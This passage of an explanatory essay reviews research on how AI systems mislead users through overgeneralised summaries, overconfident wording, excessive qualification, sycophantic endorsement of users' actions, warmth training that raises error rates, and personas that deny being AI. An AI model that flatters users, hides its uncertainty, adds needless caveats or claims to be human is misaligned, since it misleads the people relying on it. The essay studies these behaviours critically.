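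Asking for accuracy can now make models add too many qualifications. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models revise paragraphs from computer science papers. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. It added almost none when asked only to polish the writing. Two PhD students compared some of its revisions with the full papers and found most of the added qualifications redundant. This doesn't overturn the 2025 result, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising one, but it shows that counting caveats is a poor way to measure accuracy.

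### How people read general statements

A broadly worded claim misleads readers only if they think it applies broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Participants read 18 research conclusions, each written as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They rated how widely each finding applied and how credible it was on five-point scales.

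Participants rated generics as applying more widely than the other versions, by about a third of a point. Laypeople also read generics more broadly than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) and than biomedical researchers did (by 0.48). A researcher may therefore write "statins reduce the risk" with exceptions in mind that the public does not think of. These rating differences are modest, and the study did not measure whether they change anyone's decisions.

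The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated the generics even higher than laypeople did. They also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic, which participants often criticised as overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, explaining in one case that hedging "can dilute the message".

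In this experiment, findings in the past tense seemed slightly more credible than generics, while hedged findings seemed slightly less credible. Providers might worry that readers will distrust a more careful sentence, but that seems to apply to hedging and not to the past tense. "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar" is also as short as "dulaglutide controls blood sugar".

### Useful falsehoods

Teachers often simplify, and some of what they teach is false. Many pupils first learn that electrons circle the nucleus the way planets circle the sun, and unlearn it later. People sometimes call these simplifications "lies to children". Their defenders argue that a beginner who got the full account first would understand neither version.

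The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2004) that scientists rely on models and idealisations they know to be untrue. She calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods". A standard model of gases, for instance, treats molecules as perfect spheres. Real molecules have other shapes, but the difference has no effect on how a gas's pressure changes with its volume.

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists should neglect such details because too much information hides patterns. When a drop forms at a tap, physicists can treat the thread of water as a line and ignore gravity. This reveals why drops of different liquids have the same shape when they break off, which a complete description of each drop would obscure. Other philosophers reply that only the true parts of a model provide understanding and that the false parts are merely convenient.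 Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, sides with Elgin but notes that both camps require some accuracy. For example, a model's assumption about molecules can be false, but the resulting gas law must still be roughly right about real gases.

This defence covers much of what assistants leave out, but it applies poorly to the dulaglutide sentence. Ignoring the shape of molecules makes a real pattern easier to see, whereas deleting "through 26 weeks" only extends the result to a period the trial did not cover.

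Whether leaving out the limit matters depends partly on whether knowing it would change what the reader does. A student writing an essay about new diabetes drugs would probably change nothing. But a parent who hopes for weight loss because they have heard that similar drugs cause it might well reconsider after learning that BMI did not change.

Whether an omission is acceptable also depends on whether the reader can tell that something is missing. Physicists know that they are using an idealised gas and can switch to a more exact equation when they need one, but the parent doesn't know that anything was left out. Adding "in one 26-week trial" would warn the parent and show them what to ask a doctor about. A simplification stops being helpful when it leaves out something that could change a decision and the reader has no way to notice. Since an assistant often doesn't know who is asking, it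 should keep the qualifications that any likely reader might act on.

### What a summary is for

Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write. Researchers routinely go further in the discussion sections of the same papers, because they have to explain why a result matters. Readers expect a summary to explain some of this too, so a study that measures summaries against abstracts will count ordinary interpretation as error.

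The examples Peters and Chin-Yee published partly support this. In one, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a statement linking weight-loss surgery to a lower incidence of certain cancers, but kept the patient group and the comparison. This counted as an overgeneralisation, as the dulaglutide sentence did, though it would mislead far fewer people. The percentages therefore measure how often models broaden a claim. The share of summaries that would mislead someone about a decision is probably much lower.

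A summary could match a paper's abstract and still claim more than the evidence supports, because abstracts are not always cautious themselves. More than half of the 200 abstracts in the study already contained a generalized conclusion. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts became 22.8% less frequent after language models came into use, a change consistent with researchers using those models to write.

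But the objection doesn't fully excuse the models. The *Journal Watch* summaries were also written for readers who wanted to know what a study meant for their work, and they did not broaden the findings significantly. A plain style doesn't require broadening either. *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that community readers valued less jargon, clear structure, concise wording and explanations of technical terms, all of which are compatible with keeping a finding's limits. The dulaglutide result could be stated with its limits in a sentence eight words longer than LLaMA's: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their BMI."

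## Answers that sound more certain than the model is

A summary can include every limitation of the trial it describes and still be wrong. Readers need some idea of how likely it is to be right before they act on it. Language models produce numbers that provide part of this information, but users normally see only the words, which often sound more certain than the numbers justify.

### How doubt disappears before it reaches the user

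A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. If a question offers options A to D, researchers can read off the probability of each letter and treat the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability of "true". They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Confidence in this sense doesn't imply that the model feels sure of anything.

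The wording of a model's answer also need not match the number. Linguists call phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe" weakeners and phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" strengtheners. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Without special instructions, about 5% of the answers contained either kind of phrase. When asked to use them, most of the models used strengtheners more often than weakeners, and 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong.

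Training and the provider's instructions can change the wording again. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told models to say they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, whatever their actual confidence. Depending on the instruction, GPT-3.5 wrote "I am sure" or "I am not sure" about the same correct answer to a physics question. A one-line instruction can therefore set how confident an assistant sounds. The same kind of instruction removed "often" from the insurance reply.

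Readers seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so an assistant can convey certainty without claiming it. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, which few could answer from their own knowledge, along with the opening words of an AI system's answer. They asked whether people would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt, as in "I think it's...". They relied on plain statements such as "The answer is..." about as often as on expressions of certainty.

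### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often answers are right. As Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a calibrated model that reports a confidence of 0.45 should be right about 45 times out of 100. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into M bins by confidence, compare average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

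ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its confidence scores fall into two bins.

| Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference | Difference × share of answers |
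|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The model's ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so it is slightly overconfident. Now suppose the assistant words all 100 answers in the same assured way, and readers give each a 90% chance of being right. All their ratings fall into one bin, and the model got 20 + 51 = 71 answers right, so the readers' ECE is 0.90 − 0.71 = 0.19.

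The calibration gap is the difference between the model's own confidence and the confidence users place in its answers. The model's average confidence is 0.76 and the readers' is 0.90, a gap of 14 percentage points. Subtracting the model's calibration error (0.05) from the readers' (0.19) gives the same figure here because both are overconfident. Readers match the model's confidence on the 60 safer answers, so the whole gap comes from the 40 shakier ones, where they are 35 points more confident than the model.

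Those readers also can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers call the ability to do so discrimination and measure it with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. If ties count as half, the model in the example scores about 0.70, and the readers, who are equally confident in every answer, score 0.5.

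### What people think models know

Steyvers and colleagues measured both gaps in a study of three language models and 301 American participants, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, participants read each answer with the model's default explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

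The participants' calibration error was much higher than the models' in every case. Participants were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. That confidence was a fairly useful guide to which answers to doubt, but hardly any of this information reached the people reading the explanations. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

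A second experiment varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanation. People were sensibly less confident in answers that said "I am not sure". But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with a statement of confidence. With GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that length made no difference. An assistant can therefore mislead people about its reliability just by giving longer explanations.

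The researchers then simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps narrowed, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could better tell when the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer themselves and the experiment gave them no way to find it.

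The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers chose them from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to a more reliable assistant would guess too high. This doesn't explain the poor discrimination, though, because a reader can sort strong answers from weak ones whatever the overall success rate.

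Later models have the same problem. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded. They trained a small program on such ratings and used it to score models' answers. Without an instruction to hedge, GPT-5 mini's wording had an ECE of 0.48 on SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain reduced this to 0.34. On an easier set, the same instruction reduced the error from 0.25 to 0.21. Even with the instruction, the model's wording still matched its accuracy poorly.

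Ulmer and colleagues describe a test closer to ordinary use. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher and date. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

### What happens when an assistant says it isn't sure

If leaving out doubt misleads people, restoring it should help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this with realistic answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, choosing them so that exactly half were wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. In a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not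 sure, but it seems", and in a third, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, raising accuracy by about nine points. That brought people roughly back to the accuracy of those who had no AI system, which is less surprising given that the system was wrong half the time. The impersonal phrase was at least as honest but seems to have worked less well, although the difference in accuracy between the two was not statistically significant.

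Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in this experiment at random, on right and wrong answers alike, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were wrong. People in the "I'm not sure" group did about equally well on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%), so the benefit apparently came from people being more cautious in general. Participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The "I'm not sure" group was also less willing to use the system in future, which gives a provider a reason to leave the hedge out.

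### Hedges that readers misread

People read different degrees of doubt into the same word. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people's interpretations of "possible" ranged from 17% to 89% probability. Interpretations also shift with the stakes. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

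Overconfidence also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models about 7,500 questions in each of five languages, instructing them to express certainty or doubt. Among GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, and the rates for French, German and Japanese fell in between. They then recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair, and tested how often they would rely on different phrases in both languages.

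GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, as Japanese speakers themselves tend to do. But the bilingual participants gave less weight to a hedge in Japanese than to one in English, and they were also more likely to rely on strongly worded answers in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues calculate "overreliance risk" by multiplying the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong by the rate at which people rely on such answers. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English (0.113 × 0.663) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.149 × 0.789). These figures cover only strongly worded answers, which are rarer in Japanese, so Japanese users may not be misled more often overall. Still, a provider can't test its hedges in English and assume that a translation will have the same effect.

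Models and people also differ in how they use these phrases. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected ratings of 115 expressions from earlier psychological research. They then used GPT-4o's answers to science questions to calculate the value for each expression that best predicted whether an answer containing it was correct.

| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
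|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |
| "sure" | 83% | 84% |

A reader who takes "very likely" at its ordinary value would badly overrate those answers. "Sure" means about what it should, and "I think" is slightly too modest, so the model's phrases are also in the wrong order. The right-hand column describes a pattern in GPT-4o's results, not the model's understanding of the words. Some of the values are probably unstable. The zero for "likely" may reflect a handful of wrong answers, and the paper acknowledges that rare phrases are hard to estimate. The ranking could easily change with another model or set of questions.

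### Displays that reduce checking

Numbers or colours could avoid the ambiguity of words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three such displays on 192 people, again with eight medical questions and an AI system that was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. A third saw the text with less certain words in darker red. The fourth saw no uncertainty information.

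The coloured words made people agree with the AI system more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% without a display. The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. They clicked on the sources for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

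Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the diagram clear enough to judge the answer from it alone. That would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but such scores are often overconfident. The red shading can also mislead because it reflects how probable each word was when the model wrote it, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, may not be what users mean by uncertainty. Words in a true statement can have low probability simply because there was another way to phrase it, while words in a false statement can have high probability.

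Each display used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fine detail from the effect of the method. The result still matters to designers because a display meant to show uncertainty can give people another reason to trust the machine, much as a progress bar can reassure them about work they never see.

### Why models learn to sound sure

Some of the overconfidence comes from preference training. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after this stage, examined the human judgements used in it, and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Training on their choices therefore discourages a model from expressing doubt. Steyvers and colleagues add that raters tend to favour long, detailed explanations, which in their own experiment inflated confidence.

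Steyvers and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters. Once a model has written an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer, which will usually be an argument for it. They did not test this, but if it is right, better raters would solve only part of the problem.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way developers grade models also encourages overconfident answers. It compares models to students taking an exam that gives marks for correct answers and nothing for blanks. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing right. A guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model that always guesses will rank highest. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would improve the expected score only when the chance of being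 right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, therefore want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

One benchmark that does track guessing is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. In other words, it measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted to not knowing. Artificial Analysis published the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and those for the Claude and Gemini models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The rates differ enormously:

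| Model | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

These rates are the share of questions a model got wrong out of those it either got wrong or declined, so they can differ widely from the share of its answers that are wrong. For example, a model that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, got 59 wrong and declined 41 would have a hallucination rate of 59%, but only 6% of its answers would be wrong. A model that got 300 right and 28 wrong and declined the other 672 would have a rate of 4%, but nearly 9% of its answers would be wrong. The rate also doesn't measure how a model words its answers. The spread in rates does show that leading models can avoid guessing, since some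 of them decline most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong.

### The case against constant hedging

Providers can fairly reply that expressing more doubt is not always better. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that is right 60% of the time could attach 60% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. Its users would learn nothing about which answers to check. The standing notice that an assistant "can make mistakes" has the same problem. Caveats on every answer also add length, and readers may learn to skip them.

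Declining to answer has a drawback too, because the model also withholds correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Even with an AUC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of them. Few companies would accept losing that many correct answers, and many users wouldn't either.

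They propose instead that the model answer but hedge when its confidence is low. "I'm not certain" would mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. This keeps useful guesses and marks them as guesses. Hedging this way can't flag errors that a model makes consistently, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes".

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is compatible with this argument, even though random hedges improved people's accuracy, because their AI system was wrong half the time and almost any extra suspicion was worthwhile. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers, and they would soon stop checking. The objection is a good one against blanket hedging, but it doesn't justify removing a hedge that distinguishes a weak answer from a strong one. Judging by the AUC figures, models can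 often make that distinction, though far from perfectly.

### When missing doubt changes a decision

Leaving out doubt is harmless when there is hardly any. If a model is right 99% of the time about capital cities, a plain "It's Nouakchott" gives the user an accurate impression of its reliability. It is also harmless when the user will test the answer anyway, as a programmer does by running the code, or when an error would not matter, as with most dinner ideas.

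An answer that sounds too certain misleads when readers would have acted differently had they known how confident the model was. Suppose the traveller's voucher is worth $400, her insurance claim is worth $1,000, and reading the policy would settle whether it covers her. Suppose the model is well calibrated and puts the chance of cover at 60%, but its cheerful reply leaves her 95% sure. At 60%, turning down the voucher without reading the policy is worth $600 on average. Reading it first is worth $760, because she can still take the voucher if the claim would fail, so the check is worth $160. At 95%, the check seems worth only $20, and she may reasonably skip it.

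In that example, a hedge would have given her a reason to open the policy before choosing, even though giving up the voucher is the better bet at either figure. A provider therefore can't excuse a missing hedge by showing that the answer was probably right.

However, a well-calibrated hedge might not have been enough. Most travel policies do cover a parent's illness, so the model could have been 95% confident about policies in general and given the same answer every time. She needed to know whether the answer was based on *her* policy. The provider could have told her it wasn't without estimating a probability, because its software had recorded the failed search.

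## Friendly and human-like framing

The reply about the traveller's insurance sounded cheerful as well as confident. Suppose the assistant had written, "I'm so sorry about your dad! You're covered, and you're absolutely right to hold out for the full amount. When my own father was ill, my insurer paid within a week." The warmth could make a guess seem more reliable than it is, and "absolutely right" could overstate the merit of her position. The story about a sick father would falsely imply that the assistant is a person with a family.

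### Warmer models make more mistakes

A friendly tone matters more if it changes more than the tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They define a model's warmth as how much its output leads users to infer good intentions. Their measure rises when the wording suits a friend or mentor and falls when it suits a stranger or examiner.

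The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation. They told it not to change the meaning or the facts, and checked a sample of 50 rewrites. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen 32B. This should have taught the models a warmer style without teaching them new falsehoods.

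Before and after this training, the models answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. Most models correctly reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that a warmer one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", an answer that someone with chest pain could act on.

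The researchers also added a sentence to each question. In that sentence, the user expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a false belief.

| Message to the model | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

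These figures come from several analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* give a larger increase of 10 to 30 points. The averages reach only the bottom of that range, and only when the user sounds sad or states something false, which is also when correcting the user matters most and seems least kind.

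Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the five models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Retraining itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors, though the cold replies differed from the warm ones in directness as well as warmth. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

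The warm models, except the smallest Llama, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem. The models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to use it to contradict people.

Ibrahim and colleagues are not sure how far their findings apply to real products. Companies use more elaborate training, and people may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question, but makers of companion apps may train on far more emotional conversations than those in the study. All five models are also old by now, and the study does not rule out a model that is both warm and accurate.

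The study did not test whether people believe a wrong answer more readily when it sounds warm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In one experiment, 804 people read advice in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how good they found the advice or how capable they found the system. If the same holds for factual answers, people would rate a warm model about as highly as a neutral one, even when warmth training has made it wrong more often.

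### Telling users that they are right

In that paper, Cheng and colleagues mainly study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image instead of a factual claim. In one of their examples, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the reply is "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it disagrees with what they wrote.

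The researchers measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and where the community had ruled that they had, the models endorsed the poster in 51% of cases.
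- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed 47%.

The paper's headline claim, which newspapers repeated, is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points, since 48, 51 and 47 average about 49, and a relative increase over the Reddit community's rate of zero is undefined. That rate is zero because the researchers picked only posts on which the verdict had gone against the poster, though individual commenters may well have dissented. The models' 51% is striking either way, but a model probably differs less from a typical person than from a crowd's verdict.

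Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit community had blamed the person they were playing. They read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the community. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, they rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

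| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects shrank as the setting became more realistic, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. Half a point on a seven-point scale is still a noticeable change after one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

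People also rated the flattering version's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its competence and integrity more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

This last result suggests that the damage comes from the false belief that the adviser is impartial. A user who hears "you were right" learns something only if the adviser would have answered differently had they been wrong. Suppose a user is as likely to be right as wrong, and the model endorses 90% of people who are right (an invented figure) and 51% of those who are wrong, as in the Reddit test. Its approval should then raise the user's chance of being right from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51), or about 64%. If the user assumes the adviser would endorse only 10% of those who are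 wrong, as an impartial one might, the same approval seems to raise the chance to 90%. A user can make this mistake even while knowing that the adviser is software.

### Flattery compared with what

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, responded to the paper with *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, she says subtle flattery is appealing partly because "it makes us feel good."

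In a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect, and described sycophancy as a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questioned the method, including the choice of human baseline. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They argued that an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider should agree with a person at different rates, and that users often want one system to fill all these roles, so they conceded that any single baseline is imperfect. This weakens the 49% figure, but the experiments don't depend on it, because they randomly assigned people to a flattering or a critical reply.

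The experiments always compared a flattering model with one that disapproved of the user, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took attempts at a "neutral" reply as approval. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), compares a flattering model with one that presents several perspectives and takes no side.

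Cheng and colleagues also didn't include people who had no AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann did in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

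The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. This biased advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 experts expected it to push them further apart. It also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, most of the convergence disappeared, but people did not end up measurably further apart than if they had decided alone.

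Conlon and Schwardmann think that people discount the flattery they are used to and still learn something from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. If so, sycophancy makes advice less useful, but not worse than no advice. This may not apply to quarrels. A chatbot can tell an investor how a fund works, but when two sisters argue, it has only the account that one of them typed. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view, which is what the user most needed to hear.

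The two papers also seem to disagree about what users like. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But the ordinary one already flattered them, whereas Cheng and colleagues' alternative told people they were in the wrong. People may want some flattery but dislike too much, in which case companies have little reason to add more or to remove what is there. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, some as recent as Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

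### Feelings, memories and human identities

An assistant can also misrepresent itself. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world outside itself. In superficial state deception, it suggests that it has a feeling or capacity that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity that it has, as when a robot turns its head away from someone undressing but keeps recording through a camera in its back.

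Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind and compares it to betrayal. He doubts that the superficial kind is really deception. People can't inspect one another's minds and have to judge feelings by behaviour, so he thinks a robot that consistently behaves as if it cared gives the same kind of evidence as a friend. Critics can answer that a friend's behaviour is good evidence partly because friends are built like us, and that developers can train a model to produce affectionate words without any feeling behind them.

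"You're covered" is a claim about the outside world, while "I'm so sorry about your dad" suggests a feeling. Whether the second is true depends on whether language models feel anything, which is unsettled. The answer hardly matters to the traveller, who would make the same decision about the voucher either way. It could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend an evening with friends or with a companion app.

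Claims of personal experience are easier to judge. "When my own father was ill, my insurer paid within a week" describes events that never happened, whichever theory of mind is correct. Danaher defends apparent feelings on the grounds that it is hard to know what goes on inside anyone, but that difficulty doesn't arise here. The traveller would also treat the claim as evidence, taking it as a report from someone whose insurer had paid.

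An AI system that claims to be human combines superficial and hidden deception. The claim suggests a body, a career and perhaps a professional licence that the system lacks. It also conceals what the system has, such as a company's instructions and the ability to hold thousands of similar conversations at once. A user who believed the claim might share a secret, take medical advice or fall in love because they thought they were talking to a person.

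### How often models disclose that they are AI

Researchers test this by giving a model a human role and then asking about its identity. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) and *RealityTest* (2026) sort the answers into those that acknowledge being AI, those that claim to be human or deny being AI, and ambiguous ones, such as "The question of identity is complex and philosophical." A low disclosure rate can therefore reflect evasion as well as lies.

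Models disclose that they are AI much less often when they are assigned a professional role. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with questions about the source of their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when the instructions assigned a professional role. Disclosure also varied widely between roles. On the first question, models disclosed in 35% of answers as financial advisors but in under 4% as neurosurgeons, even though patients have more reason than most people to care whether they are talking to a real surgeon.

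A general instruction to be honest barely helped, raising disclosure from 23% to 26%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 67%. The models could evidently give the honest answer but needed explicit permission to step outside the role. A company that writes such a role without that sentence is therefore responsible for much of the resulting deception, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

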